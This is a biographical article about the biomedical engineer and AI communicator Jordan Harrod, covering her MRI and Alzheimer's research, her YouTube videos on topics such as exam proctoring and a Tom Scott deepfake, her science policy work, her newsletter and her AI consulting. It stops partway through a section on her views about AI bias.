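# Jordan Harrod: neuroengineering researcher and AI communicator

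## Education and doctoral research

Jordan Harrod is an American biomedical engineer who earned a PhD in the Harvard–MIT program in Health Sciences and Technology (HST). Since starting that degree in 2018, she has also explained artificial intelligence to a general audience on YouTube. Her doctoral research on the brain first focused on anesthesia and pain, and later on Alzheimer's disease. A 2021 MIT News profile, *Jordan Harrod*, presented machine learning as both her research tool and the subject of her videos.

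### Cornell and Stanford

Harrod traces her interest in the field to sports injuries that left her with chronic pain and made her want to build tools for patients like herself. She graduated from Cornell University in 2018, in its first class to complete a degree in biomedical engineering. Her early work was in tissue engineering, the making of replacement body parts. She worked in the laboratories of Lawrence Bonassar and Lara Estroff on the places where the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee, anchors to bone. A soft material tears away easily from a hard one if the stiffness changes abruptly, and the natural anchor avoids this with a gradual change in mineral content. Harrod tried to reproduce the anchor with small cores of bone that had a mineral gradient. She tested how much pull the constructs withstood and wrote scripts to analyze the gradients.

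In a March 2025 interview, AI6P's *AISW #056*, Harrod said that she had expected to go into tissue engineering but did not much like wet-lab work and had "more of an affinity for the computational side". She also saw health data as a messy, mostly unused resource. A contact at Cornell who worked on AI ethics introduced her to AI.

In the summer of 2017, Harrod worked on machine learning for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) in Lei Xing's laboratory at Stanford University. She told MIT News that she had known nothing about machine learning before then and learned it as she went.

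There she encountered the problem of MRI reconstruction, which is turning a scanner's measurements into an image. The scanner sends radio pulses into the body and records the signal that hydrogen atoms return. Each recorded value measures how strongly one pattern of stripes, coarse or fine, appears in the image. Given a full set of values, a standard calculation (the inverse Fourier transform) adds the stripes together to produce the picture. The scanner collects the values row by row, so a sharper image takes longer, and the patient's breathing and heartbeat cause movement during the scan.

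To save time, the operator can record only some of the rows, say one in four. In symbols, the scanner then delivers

y = MFx + noise,

where x is the image, F is the Fourier transform and M is a mask that keeps the chosen rows. Many different images now fit the same measurements y. If the software simply puts zeros in the missing rows, errors appear. When the gaps are regular, ghost copies of the anatomy fold over one another, an effect called aliasing.

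A trained model selects one of the possible images. Researchers delete rows from complete scans and train a neural network to recover the complete image from each degraded one. For a new patient, the network produces an image, and in many systems the software then restores the rows that the scanner measured, so the result stays consistent with the data. The remaining rows are inferred from earlier patients' scans. The inference is usually good, but it can smooth away a small lesion or add one that does not exist.

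Harrod's own project dealt largely with errors in MRI images. She wrote code that added motion and aliasing artifacts to images, creating training examples with known answers, and built a neural network to detect the artifacts. Another network was meant for real-time scans, which produce a series of frames. By December 2017, she, Morteza Mardani, John Pauly and Xing had an abstract on improving MRI's time resolution at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

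### The Harvard–MIT program

HST sends its doctoral engineers to introductory courses alongside medical students and then into hospitals, whereas students in an ordinary engineering PhD may never meet a patient. Harrod told AI6P that HST students work with inpatients for six months, in internal medicine, intensive care or cardiology. The program has more future doctors than engineers. Blodgett (2026) reported that that year's graduates earned 31 medical degrees and 22 PhDs in Harrod's track, Medical Engineering and Medical Physics.

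Harrod chose the program for its hospital work. She thought researchers often underrated the clinical perspective, and she wanted her results to carry over to real patients. The clinical training also taught her to read the structured notes that doctors enter into a patient's record, a useful skill because her dissertation would depend on such records. Her biography at The Juice lists fellowships from the National Science Foundation and from GEM, a consortium that supports students from underrepresented groups in science and engineering.

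### Arousal, anesthesia and pain

At MIT, Harrod moved into neuroengineering, which uses engineering and data analysis to measure, model or alter nervous system activity. She had no background in neuroscience. Her supervisors were Emery Brown, an anesthesiologist and professor of computational neuroscience, and Ed Boyden, a neuroscientist whose group builds tools for observing and controlling the brain.

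In 2021, MIT News reported that Harrod was studying how parts of the brain produce consciousness and arousal (wakefulness), and how the brain processes pain signals in different states of consciousness. Arousal centers are small clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain, many of them in the brainstem and hypothalamus, that send signals to keep the rest of the brain awake. Their functions overlap, so studying one at a time reveals little about how an animal wakes or loses consciousness. Harrod said that researchers were still learning how the centers work together, "or what happens if you turn one off".

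Brown's team studied arousal in mice and applied statistical methods to large datasets of activated brain regions. The profile gives no further detail on the recordings and no results. In this kind of analysis, researchers typically record each animal's state, such as awake or anesthetized, and the activity of each region. They then use a statistical model to estimate how the probability of being awake changes with activity in one region while activity in the others stays fixed. With many regions, a few will match the animal's state by chance, and the analysis has to allow for that. Even a reliable match doesn't show that the region causes wakefulness, since the region may be active because the animal is awake. To test the direction of causation, an experimenter has to switch the region on or off and see whether the animal's state changes.

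Switching a brain region on or off is a form of neuromodulation, which means deliberately changing nerve or brain activity, for example by electrical stimulation. Descriptions of Harrod's work in these years centered on neuromodulation. AI Talk's June 2021 podcast page, *Jordan Harrod on being an AI researcher and educator*, describes her as using it to understand pain and consciousness and developing new tools for brain stimulation. The University of Delaware's undated biography, *Jordan Harrod*, places her work between machine learning and non-invasive brain-machine interfaces, which exchange signals with the brain from outside the skull. In July 2023, The Juice described her as applying deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, to non-invasive brain stimulation.

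The practical hope was for better anesthesia. A general anesthetic has to keep the patient unconscious, prevent memories and damp the body's response to surgery, since an unconscious patient's nervous system can still react to injury. If researchers knew which circuits govern wakefulness and which process pain, an anesthesiologist could target each separately and adjust the doses for each patient. Harrod called the mouse work "another step toward creating better anesthesia regimens for individual patients", but said she had not realized how hard it is to apply such research to people. Stimulation might also one day treat chronic pain without drugs. These were all aims, and none became the subject of her dissertation.

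### The Alzheimer's dissertation

By March 2025 Harrod's research topic had changed. She told AI6P that she was studying how sleep disorders relate to Alzheimer's disease and projecting whether interventions at different stages would change patients' outcomes. She called the subject "accidentally timely" because the public had begun to discuss sleep and dementia. Brown and Boyden remained her supervisors.

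Harrod's research question changed again before she finished her doctorate. She had started by asking how sleep affects Alzheimer's disease and ended up asking how far the published links between the two can be trusted. Boyden's laboratory page, Synthetic Neurobiology Group's *Jordan Harrod*, describes the work as an analysis of factors that lead to a *diagnosis* of Alzheimer's, including some that reflect the structure of the medical system. The abstract in her defense announcement, Harvard-MIT HST's *Impact of Sleep-Related Factors in Alzheimer’s Disease*, has the same emphasis.

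Her argument starts from the fact that most large datasets identify Alzheimer's by clinicians' recorded diagnoses. Anything that changes how often people see clinicians, or which ones they see, can therefore change the number of recorded cases even if it has no effect on the brain. Suppose two groups of 1,000 older people each contain 100 with the disease, and one group takes a sedative. If doctors attribute some of that group's forgetfulness to the drug, they may diagnose 60 cases among the sedative users and 80 in the other group. The records would then show a quarter fewer cases among the users, and the drug would look protective. If the users instead saw doctors more often and received 90 diagnoses, the drug would look dangerous.

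Harrod tested this on two datasets. One came from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), which pools standardized records from federally funded Alzheimer's research centers across the United States. *Exploring the combined effects of sleep apnea and APOE-e4 on biomarkers*, which drew on 21 of the centers, reports that the collection began in 2005 and that volunteers are assessed about once a year. The other dataset consisted of electronic health records from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system. NACC examines everyone on a similar schedule, so a diagnosis there should depend less on who happens to visit a doctor, but the people who enroll are not typical. In *Linking sleep apnea and arthritis in the National Alzheimer Coordinating Center Cohort*, Irfan, Pal and colleagues (2026) analyzed 17,013 of them and described the cohort as referral-based and its sleep apnea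 as self-reported, so people with undiagnosed sleep apnea are counted as not having it. In the hospital records, both the exposure and the diagnosis depend on the patient seeking care.

#### Sleep apnea

Researchers usually describe sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, as a risk. The meta-analysis *Sleep disorders increase the risk of dementia, Alzheimer’s disease, and cognitive decline* pooled seven studies and found a hazard ratio of 1.45 (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 1.69), meaning that people with apnea developed Alzheimer's at about one and a half times the rate of people without it. Results varied across the seven studies by more than chance would explain, and their pattern suggested that small studies with null results were missing, so the true figure may be lower.

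In the NACC data, Harrod found an apparent effect in the opposite direction, but whether apnea looked protective depended on how she measured it. A lifetime measure uses a person's diagnoses over their whole life, while a time-varying measure lets exposure change over time. If a woman enrolls at 70, learns at 76 that she has apnea and remains in the study until 80, a crude lifetime measure would count all ten years as years with apnea. A time-varying measure would count six years without it and four with it.

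The choice matters because of immortal time bias. To be diagnosed with apnea at 76, the woman had to stay in the study until then, and very likely had to stay free of dementia. The crude measure counts those six dementia-free years as years with apnea. This could plausibly explain the protective effect, although the abstract includes neither a mechanism nor the measure that produced it. Either way, a finding that depends on how those years are counted is poor evidence that apnea protects the brain.

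Harrod also found that key risk associations changed depending on who reported the patient's symptoms. A husband who shares the patient's bedroom may notice both interrupted breathing and early memory lapses, while a daughter who visits once a month may notice neither. The associations may therefore partly reflect what the person reporting was able to observe, rather than the patient's condition alone.

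#### Benzodiazepines

Harrod used the hospital records to study benzodiazepines, sedatives that doctors prescribe for anxiety, insomnia and seizures. She used target trial emulation, in which the researcher first describes the randomized trial that would answer the question, including who may enter, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts and what counts as an outcome. The researcher then finds patients in the records who fit that plan and follows them as if they had enrolled. Starting everyone's follow-up at a defined moment removes errors such as immortal time bias. Because the treatments were not randomly assigned, the researcher still has to adjust for differences between patients who received the drug and those who did not.

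Here too the exposure at first looked protective. The association weakened substantially after Harrod adjusted for how much patients used the healthcare system. Access to primary care and the prescribing doctor's specialty emerged as important confounders, meaning they were linked both to getting the drug and to getting the diagnosis. The abstract gives no sample sizes or effect estimates for either dataset, so it is unclear how much the association weakened.

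Other researchers had worried about a bias in the opposite direction. Anxiety and agitation can be early symptoms of dementia, so a doctor may prescribe the sedative because the disease has already begun, which can make the drug look like the cause. *Benzodiazepine Use and the Risk of Dementia*, a study of claims to Medicare (the US insurance program for older people), tried to avoid this bias by looking at patients who took the drugs for neck problems, among other comparisons. It found little evidence of increased risk. This finding and Harrod's result are consistent with the drugs having little effect on Alzheimer's risk in either direction, though neither analysis proves that.

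Studies of sleep drugs continue to report harm. Gallagher (2026), in *Ambien, Melatonin, and More*, described a 15-year study of 3,068 older adults in which people who took sleep medication at least five times a month had a higher risk of dementia. Harrod's criticism applies fully to this study if the researchers relied on diagnoses from routine care, but much less if they tested every participant for dementia on the same schedule.

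Her adjustment for doctor visits can remove part of the disease process along with the bias. Alzheimer's develops over many years before diagnosis, and people in that early phase may see doctors more often because something already feels wrong. Brain scans, blood markers or autopsies would give a cleaner test because they do not depend on a clinician recording a diagnosis. The dissertation gives good reason to distrust many reported associations, but it does not settle whether apnea or sedatives harm the brain.

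### Completion of the PhD

When Harrod entered the program, she expected to finish in May 2024. In March 2025 she told AI6P that she would finish that year, though uncertain university funding had made the exact timing unclear. She defended her dissertation on April 28, 2026, before a committee chaired by the MIT statistician Roy Welsch. MIT's commencement book, *Honoring the graduates of 2026* (2026), lists her among the doctoral recipients for the May 28 ceremony. The book marks degrees awarded the previous September or February, and her entry has no such mark, so her PhD dates from May 2026, about eight years after she began.

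## The YouTube channel since 2018

Harrod started her YouTube channel in 2018, at the same time as her PhD. The launch is often dated to 2019, but the better evidence is for 2018. In August 2021 MIT News wrote that she had begun the hobby three years earlier, and in March 2025 Harrod told AI6P that she had started "a little under seven years ago". AI4K12's *EverydAI*, an entry in a directory of materials for teaching AI, also dates the series from 2018.

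Harrod first called the channel everydAI, a play on "everyday", and described its subject as "the ways we interact with artificial intelligence every day". The early videos typically ran five to ten minutes, and the directory recommends them for anyone from middle school up. She told MIT News that she hadn't seen many people discussing AI and machine learning casually, so she decided to do it for fun. In *Enhancing Medical Technology With Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2022), she said that few researchers wanted to communicate their work other than by giving talks, and that she hoped her videos would reach people who would never come across a public lecture.

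Harrod had an earlier channel, where she posted weekly for about three months and then quit. She told almost no one about the new one for six months because she was afraid people would hate it. She said so in an email interview with NameOfUser57, a contributor to the fan-written YouTube encyclopedia Wikitubia, when she had about 60,000 subscribers and more than 130 videos.

### How Harrod makes a video

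Harrod starts every script with a question. In *v0*, an August 2024 newsletter post, she explained that she researches and writes an answer, which raises more questions for her to research. The post is a series of questions and answers, the same format she uses for scripts. Some of her video titles keep the opening question, such as "Can AI Recognize You From Your Walk?"

Harrod says that a video of about ten minutes takes several days of research, interviews with experts and more than 10,000 words of writing. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a ten-minute script has room for about 1,500 words, so she cuts at least 85 percent of what she writes. As an example, she described reading case law on legal personhood until 2 a.m. to answer a question that she would almost certainly cut from the video.

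Harrod told NameOfUser57 that a larger project could take a few weeks, while a video about one recent research paper took a few hours. The thumbnail took another 30 to 60 minutes. Her least favorite video was an early one about AI playing the computer game Dota 2. She thought she hadn't understood the game well enough to discuss it, and the commenters had noticed.

She has never liked editing. She hired an editor for a time, but by 2025 she was editing the videos herself with Descript, an AI-powered program. She told AI6P that she tries to avoid AI-generated images and video in her own work.

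### The exam-proctoring video

Harrod's most-watched video explains how AI proctors work and whether they can detect cheating in online exams. When the pandemic moved courses online in 2020, universities needed a way to supervise exams taken at home. MIT News reported that many students had used the video to learn how the software detects cheating.

A typical proctoring program records the student's webcam, microphone and screen. It may also log keystrokes, copying and pasting, and any switch to another window. Before the exam, the student often holds up an identity card so the software can compare the photograph with the face on camera.

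During the exam, the software looks for events that its designers associate with cheating. One model checks that exactly one face is in view, another estimates where the student is looking, and a third detects speech. If the student looks away for too long or a second voice is audible, the program marks that point in the recording. Some programs combine the marks into a suspicion score, sometimes by comparing each student with the rest of the class. An instructor or a hired reviewer is supposed to watch the marked passages and decide what happened.

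All of these signals can occur without cheating. A student may look away to think, or a roommate may walk in. Face detection can also fail in poor light, and some systems have worked less well on darker skin. But a phone propped just below the webcam may not trigger any of them.

Even a fairly accurate program can flag more honest students than cheaters, because most students are honest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 students cheat, and the program flags 60 percent of the cheaters and 10 percent of everyone else. It flags 30 cheaters and 95 honest students, and misses the other 20 cheaters. If the instructor treats every flag as proof, 76 percent of the accusations are false.

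An explanation of such a system can help honest students avoid being wrongly flagged, but it can also help students who are looking for its blind spots. Harrod described the value of her explanations differently, telling MIT News that she enjoyed seeing commenters "get curious about AI applications they had never heard of before".

### The Tom Scott deepfake

In 2021 Tom Scott, a British YouTuber known for short educational videos, asked Harrod to make a deepfake of him for $100. A deepfake is video or audio in which AI makes a person appear to say or do something they did not. Scott wanted a complete replacement, "an automated digital puppet", Halfacree reported in *Scientist Jordan Harrod Builds an "AI Tom Scott" Deepfake*. He ruled out the usual method of putting a famous face on an actor's body. Harrod's premise was that Scott's fans were getting better at imitating his videos and that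 one would eventually try machine learning, since he had put so much free training data online.

The puppet's script came from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Resemble.ai, a commercial voice-cloning service, produced speech in Scott's voice. For the face, Harrod drew on research papers about face swapping and face generation with generative adversarial networks (GANs).

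A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into an image, G(z). The discriminator D examines an image and estimates the probability that it is real. Training looks for

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real image and E is an average over many examples. The discriminator's settings change to increase this total, which rewards it for scoring real images near 1 and fakes near 0. The generator's settings change to reduce it, which rewards fakes that score as real. If the generator came to match the real images perfectly, the discriminator could do no better than answer one half every time.

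This basic design produces plausible faces but gives no control over whose face appears or what it does. A talking deepfake also has to show the same person from frame to frame and move the mouth in time with the speech. Viewers easily notice errors in these because they know how a talking face should move.

Halfacree judged the result imperfect but surprisingly convincing. Harrod did not say exactly which tools she had used because she didn't want to encourage imitators, but Scott linked to several of the project's sources. Scott told viewers to judge the fake as the work of one person with $100 and no body or voice doubles. He asked anyone who thought they could do better, including governments, not to try it on him.

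Harrod discussed the danger again the next year, telling Mitchell that synthetic speech had good uses, such as realistic dubbing into other languages, but was easy to exploit because "you don't actually need any real expertise" to find a system that will produce it.

Deepfakes quickly became cheaper to make. In early 2023 Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, made a fake video of himself giving a lecture. WHYY's *It takes a few dollars and 8 minutes to create a deepfake* gives the cost in its title. Mollick used one photograph and 60 seconds of audio, according to his own account in One Useful Thing, *A quick and sobering guide to cloning yourself*. The delivery was stiff and the mouth moved a little strangely, but a viewer who didn't know him well might not have noticed. The process also took less work, which mattered at least as much as the lower price,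 because Mollick combined a few cheap consumer tools where Harrod had worked from research papers.

By July 2024, a digital double that spoke typed text was an ordinary commercial product, much like what Scott had wanted three years earlier. A journalist at GZERO Media (2024) made one with Synthesia, an AI video service.

Scott had worried about fans and governments, but people selling supplements have also used the technology. Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025) described how David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of children's public health at the University of Liverpool, learned from a colleague that he was on TikTok. Someone had altered footage of him speaking at a conference about health inequality so that he appeared to discuss "thermometer leg". He had no TikTok account and nothing like Scott's archive of videos.

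Harrod told AI6P that fake profiles and channels using her likeness were "super common", and that anyone could use the hundreds of hours of video and audio she had posted. She doubted whether pursuing each case was worth the effort. She also used GANs to explain that fakes are hard to detect because the people building detectors are always catching up with the newest generator.

### Nebula, Standard and the Inquisitive Fellowship

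By the time she collaborated with Scott, Harrod had joined several groups of educational video makers. One was the Inquisitive Fellowship, through which Vsauce, one of YouTube's largest science channels, invests in educational creators. In August 2020, AsapSCIENCE, another large science channel, mentioned her in a video about diversity in science.

In October 2020 Harrod joined Standard, a creator community, and began posting to Nebula, the subscription video service associated with it. She explained in BBC News' *Why popular YouTubers are building their own sites* (March 2021) that some topics would be hard to cover on YouTube. Her example was a video about how algorithms moderate hate speech, which YouTube's algorithms might flag as hate speech.

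The problem arises because an automated moderator compares a video with examples of banned material. A video explaining why a post was removed may have to show the post, and so contain some of the same words and images. Harrod added that a video rarely recovers the views it loses while restricted. YouTube's automatic systems had recently made a similar mistake when they flagged a video by Lindsay Ellis, another Nebula creator, about transphobia in popular culture.

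Harrod told NameOfUser57 that YouTube had "a hard needle to thread" in policing copyright and content without suppressing good videos. But she thought the company should support educational creators more, since it often removed their work for covering subjects such as World War II.

Nebula charged $5 a month for access to everything and had 200,000 paying subscribers in 2021. It had no recommendation algorithm, and its studio team helped with production. Harrod estimated that she earned about as much from Nebula as from the ads Google placed on her YouTube videos. Brand sponsorships on YouTube paid far more than either. She could use Nebula for difficult videos, but she had no financial reason to leave YouTube because sponsors prefer large audiences.

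According to Boyden's laboratory page, Harrod co-owned a streaming platform, very probably Nebula. Patel describes Nebula as creator-owned in *The videos that don’t work on YouTube*, an interview with its chief executive, Dave Wiskus, and Wikipedia's *Nebula (streaming service)* names Harrod among its creators. The description does not establish what kind of stake she had, because "creator-owned" can mean that creators hold shares or that they have a contractual claim on part of the company's value.

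### Audience and slowdown

The channel grew fastest in its first three years. Harrod had about 70,000 subscribers in August 2021, 84,000 in January 2023 and 85,600 in February 2025, when her videos had more than 2.42 million views. Her channel profile listed 88,800 subscribers by April 2026.

| Period | Subscribers gained | Average gain per month |
|---|---:|---:|
| Launch in 2018 to August 2021 | 70,000 | about 1,900 |
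| August 2021 to January 2023 | 14,000 | about 820 |
| January 2023 to February 2025 | 1,600 | 64 |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | 3,200 | about 230 |

The 2021 figure is rounded, but rounding can't explain the drop in growth. If the true number had been 75,000, the channel would still have gained about 530 subscribers a month over the next 17 months, eight times the later rate. The rate in the last row is a minimum, since the channel may have reached 88,800 subscribers before April 2026. It suggests a modest recovery, still far below the pace of the early years.

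Harrod also uploaded less regularly during the slowdown. She was posting weekly in 2021. In April 2023, on *Episode 26* (2023) of Lateral, a quiz podcast that Scott hosts, she mentioned her "increasingly inconsistent upload schedule". She said this was partly because the field was growing exponentially and becoming harder to follow. ChatGPT, released the previous November, had interested her but also led her to look for subjects other than language models. Later that year, she took a break from making content. She told AI6P that she let her editor go largely because she was making fewer videos and had less money coming in.

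It also coincided with a surge of public interest in AI, which could have helped an established channel on the subject but also brought many new people into covering it. The return to in-person exams may have reduced demand for her most popular video. Subscriber totals don't distinguish these effects from the effect of posting less.

Harrod had hoped to reach 100,000 subscribers, the number at which YouTube sends creators an award, before finishing her PhD. In April 2026 she was about 11,000 short, with her defense at the end of that month.

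### A part-time job

Harrod told BBC News that she was a "part-time YouTuber, full-time PhD student". In the interview with NameOfUser57, she said she was grateful that the hobby had become a second job, but did not intend to do it full-time after her doctorate. Beyond the award, she wasn't much concerned with views or subscribers. She advised new creators not to start with the aim of "blowing up", because very few do, and said she knew many excellent creators with small audiences who kept going because they enjoyed it.

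Her other ambitions also left little room for full-time video work. She told MIT News that she wanted to divide her career between laboratory research, policy and science communication. In *like Jordan Harrod*, an episode of a Nebula podcast about how science creators work, she talked to Simon Clark and Sophie Ward about her decision not to make videos full time. By 2025 she was also posting on Instagram and TikTok while finishing her dissertation and working as an AI consultant.

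## Speaking, science policy, newsletter and consulting

### Talks

In November 2019, Harrod gave a talk on AI literacy at TEDxBeaconStreet, a Boston-area event run under license from TED. AI literacy means knowing enough about how AI systems work to judge when to use them and what to believe about them. TED published the video in February 2020.

*AI Literacy, or Why Understanding AI Will Help You Every Day* (2019) compares AI literacy with computer literacy. People had to learn to use computers to take part in a society that relied on them, and Harrod argued that AI was beginning to require the same effort. She thought many people didn't know where they already encountered AI or how it might affect them. The comparison is imperfect, because people generally know when they are using a computer, whereas an AI system may rank someone's job application without the applicant knowing it exists.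 AI literacy therefore has to include recognizing where such systems are likely to be used.

In her freelance portfolio, *Strategic AI Consulting and Technical Writing Services*, Harrod later described the talk differently, as one about learning to use new AI tools and fitting them into business and personal life. By then chatbots had made AI something people chose to use, and she was selling advice on how to use it.

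In June 2020 Harrod was on the program of the first online Women in Technology Summit, a two-day event with more than 100 speakers. The organizer, WITI (2020), expected an audience of 10,000. Her session featured students and professionals inspired by science and the arts, including the aspiring astronaut Alyssa Carson and the television presenter Emily Calandrelli.

In May 2023, Harrod explained AI to teachers on the Science is Cool Unplugged podcast, in the episode *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Your Classroom with Jordan Harrod* (2023). The conversation covered ChatGPT, how developers train models, how models pick up biases, and what students could do with them in class.

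### Science policy

Harrod's policy work began before her PhD. In June 2018 she was helping March for Science, the movement behind the previous year's pro-science demonstrations, organize a free advocacy summit for students in Chicago. She was looking for speakers on technology policy, health policy, science in the media and the federal budget. For the budget session, she wanted the students to allocate the money themselves in groups.

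She explained her reasons that month in *Paper of the Week* (2018), a series on her blog. She wrote that new technology reaches people well before governments can regulate it, so scientists are among the few who can explain what it may do. She also thought researchers too often asked whether they could do something instead of whether they should.

At MIT, Harrod helped start the MIT Science Policy Review, a journal run by researchers. MIT News called her its co-founder, while Tabet (2020) signed the journal's opening editorial as "Founder and Editor-in-Chief" and thanked a founding team that most likely included Harrod. By mid-2021 she was the journal's chief operating officer.

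MIT Science Policy Review, founded in 2019, publishes free articles that review the evidence and existing policy on a scientific or technical question. The articles are aimed at the general public and at officials who make or fund science policy. The journal's first volume covered subjects including genome editing, self-driving cars and federal research funding, according to its *Open Technology Director and Communications Director Positions* (2021).

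Two or more authors write each review for MIT Science Policy Review. They submit three drafts to their editors, and anonymous reviewers assess the article before the journal accepts it, according to a call for contributors. From the second volume onward, the journal also ran interviews with experts. It has continued publishing since its founders stopped being students, and its seventh volume came out in August 2026, with articles on data centers and energy poverty and on floating nuclear plants that would desalinate seawater.

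Tabet justified the journal by saying that the public pays for research and deserves an explanation of it. He wrote that an MIT laboratory often spends nearly $500,000 to train one doctoral student, and that most of the money usually comes from federal grants. Harrod gave MIT News the same reason and added that she wanted people to understand "how different regulations affect them personally". A legislator's staff can cite a peer-reviewed journal, but few taxpayers are likely to come across it, and Harrod's YouTube channel was better suited to reaching them.

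By 2021 Harrod also chaired the External Affairs Board of MIT's Graduate Student Council, which represents graduate students on public policy. That February the Society for Neuroscience (SfN), the field's main professional association in the United States, made her one of its 20 Early Career Policy Ambassadors. SfN (2021) said it chose them for their dedication to advocacy, desire to learn more about it, and leadership experience. In August, ten of the ambassadors held 18 online meetings with congressional offices to discuss their work and ask for steady research funding, according to SfN's *September 2021* newsletter. It is unclear whether Harrod was among the ten.

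### The 2023 break

Harrod told AI6P that sometime in 2023 she "essentially stopped using AI" for about six months. She didn't like the videos she was making, and she no longer knew whether the opinions in them were her own.

Harrod didn't say where else the opinions might have come from. A creator who reacts to every product announcement can easily absorb the views of the companies and commentators she follows, and someone who drafts with a chatbot can start to adopt its suggestions. Giving up the tools would help only with the second problem, and the first called for a different kind of video. Harrod changed both her use of the tools and her videos, and used the time to ask what problems she actually had, what she thought of the tools, and how to bring them back into her work.

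Around the middle of 2023, Harrod told her newsletter subscribers that her content would take a new direction, though she hadn't yet decided which one. She knew only that she didn't want to spend each week explaining the technical details of the latest language-model update. In her August 2024 relaunch post, she said that after six months of thinking she had concluded that her interest in AI came from an interest in "why people do the things they do" and what that reveals about the things they make.

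### es machina

In August 2024, Harrod announced *es machina*, a newsletter about how people and AI systems affect each other, to a few hundred subscribers. She scheduled the first issue for August 16. The title plays on *deus ex machina*, the "god from the machine" who resolves an impossible plot. She meant it as Latin for "you are the machine", but warned readers that she had last studied the language in middle school.

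She used the newsletter for research she had cut from her videos and for ideas that had never become videos. She also planned to revisit the subjects of old videos and describe what had changed. Each issue would end with a selection of news and books. She intended to send three or four issues a month for free, with some income from affiliate links and possibly from advertisements, which she promised to label.

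Harrod's worry about whose opinions she was expressing is relevant to how she writes the newsletter. She told AI6P that she usually dictates her thoughts into her phone and gives the transcript to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with detailed instructions to keep her voice. She then opens a blank page beside Claude's draft and writes her own version. A note at the end of each issue tells readers how she used AI. The ideas therefore start with her, though Claude's draft can still influence which ones she develops and in what order.

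Around the new year, she moved the newsletter from beehiiv, its first host, to Substack. Many subscribers had missed the announcement over the holidays, so she reposted the Substack issues at the old address through the end of January. In one of them, *when your interviewer is an AI bot*, she described an automated job interview she took as someone with ADHD and rated it "0/10, would not recommend".

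That issue also advertised a two-part online workshop on AI and neurodiversity, scheduled for January 7 and 9, 2025. The workshop cost $47, including recordings. Harrod planned to teach people how to evaluate AI systems built around neurotypical behavior. For example, an interview program might mark down a candidate for stimming, the repetitive movements that many autistic people use to regulate themselves. She also planned to cover ways to use AI to support neurodivergent people in the long term.

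The newsletter soon fell behind its planned schedule. Reletter's *es machina* directory entry, from about April 2025, lists 12 issues on Substack. The latest four came out between early January and about March, roughly half as often as Harrod had intended. Two of the four were for paying subscribers, although she had no plans for a paid tier at launch.

### Consulting

By late 2024 Harrod was advertising one-hour strategy sessions and longer packages that included setting up AI tools, training staff and continuing support. She told AI6P that she worked mainly with small businesses, founders and startups with a social mission. Some people were confused that a critic of AI would help companies adopt it. She answered that she often told clients to use much less of it.

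Her example was a company with about eight employees that used 30 tools. Harrod told the company it could manage with six. She didn't name the company, say which tools it kept, or describe how the staff fared afterward.

In the method she calls "problem-first", clients start with a task they find difficult and then ask whether any tool would make it easier. Her best friend's employer had apparently done the reverse. It had staff write a script for each presentation and upload it to a voice-cloning program, which delivered the talk. Harrod pointed out that they could record themselves talking through the slides. Her friend said the staff didn't see the point of the program either.

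To find out what a company needs, Harrod starts with its employees. Many already use AI without telling their managers, a practice known as "shadow AI". Companies usually treat it as a threat, since an employee might paste confidential records into an outside service. Harrod accepts the legal concern, but she also thinks companies can learn from the practice. Employees have been experimenting on their own work, and some have found uses that management would not have thought of when choosing software for everyone.

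The employees have found a tool they like, but it may not be accurate or safe. A bookkeeper, for example, may save hours with a chatbot that occasionally gets a total wrong. Harrod's approach also relies on employees to admit to something their employer may have forbidden.

For a small business, she may interview 10 to 15 people. She tells them that she uses Granola, an automated notetaker. She says she chose it partly because it keeps its notes on her computer. She usually uploads the transcripts to Claude, or sometimes to ChatGPT, to pull out the main points. The interviews leave her computer when she uploads them, so their privacy then depends on her agreement with the client and the AI company's terms. She uses the results to write guidelines for using AI and to design training. She describes much of the job as change management, which means helping staff adopt new ways of working.

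Harrod offered individuals a "3-month AI rebrand", a one-to-one program for "repairing your relationship with AI". She based it on her own six-month break and shortened it for clients, who work through the same questions. When she chooses a tool for herself, she asks whether she is comfortable with its ethics, whether it solves a problem she has, and whether she enjoys using it.

Harrod reviewed the design of a finance news site that used AI, identified likely groups of customers and suggested how to market to them. She gave the client a written report and an hour-long meeting, as she explained in *Consulting for AI-Driven Finance News Website*. Her portfolio also includes a technical manual for an AI product. According to the portfolio, the manual cut support requests by 30 percent, but the portfolio includes no starting figure or period for the comparison.

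Harrod says she has also worked for larger clients. Her advertisement *Make AI Work for You* listed YouTube and the Gates Foundation, and her booking page on Intro, a site that sells video calls with experts, added Google. She describes the work as AI strategy and implementation but does not say how long it lasted or what she produced.

On Intro, Harrod called herself an "AI Alignment Consultant". In AI research, alignment means making a system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. She used the word in a more everyday sense. She helped businesses and creators choose and set up AI tools that suited their values and goals, but didn't offer to change how the underlying models behave.

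### Work since the PhD

Harrod was still selling consulting sessions in mid-November 2026, about six months after she received her doctorate. Her booking page, *1-on-1 AI Clarity Hour with Jordan*, listed an hour at $350 and half an hour at $140. As a PhD candidate, she had charged $27 for 15 minutes on Intro, or $108 an hour.

The hour-long session is for people who use AI at work but aren't sure they use it well or safely, and for parents and creators who have to make decisions about it. Harrod offers to explain how the systems work, show clients how to check the systems' output, and draw up a plan for learning more. The shorter session can cover anything from a career change to a company's product launch, and clients can ask her to critique a planned AI feature. She doesn't guarantee results, but one unnamed client credits her with helping its team write its first AI policy.

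Boyden's laboratory page describes Harrod's career after the PhD in the past tense, saying that she "ran a consulting practice", co-owned a streaming platform and made YouTube videos. The laboratory may write about all its former members in the past tense, and Harrod's booking page shows that she had not stopped consulting. As of November 2026, consulting is her only current work that can be confirmed. The booking page lists no employer and no research or policy post.

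## What Harrod argues about AI

Harrod gave the fullest account of her views in the March 2025 interview with AI6P. She said that coming to AI through health care had made her ask who owns what people create and what comes from their bodies.

### Bias as a choice

Harrod argues that no AI system can be free of bias: "You just get to choose what the bias is." Her example is an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It passed over many Black patients because it relied on health-care spending. To fix it, she said, "you'd have to bias it in the other direction."

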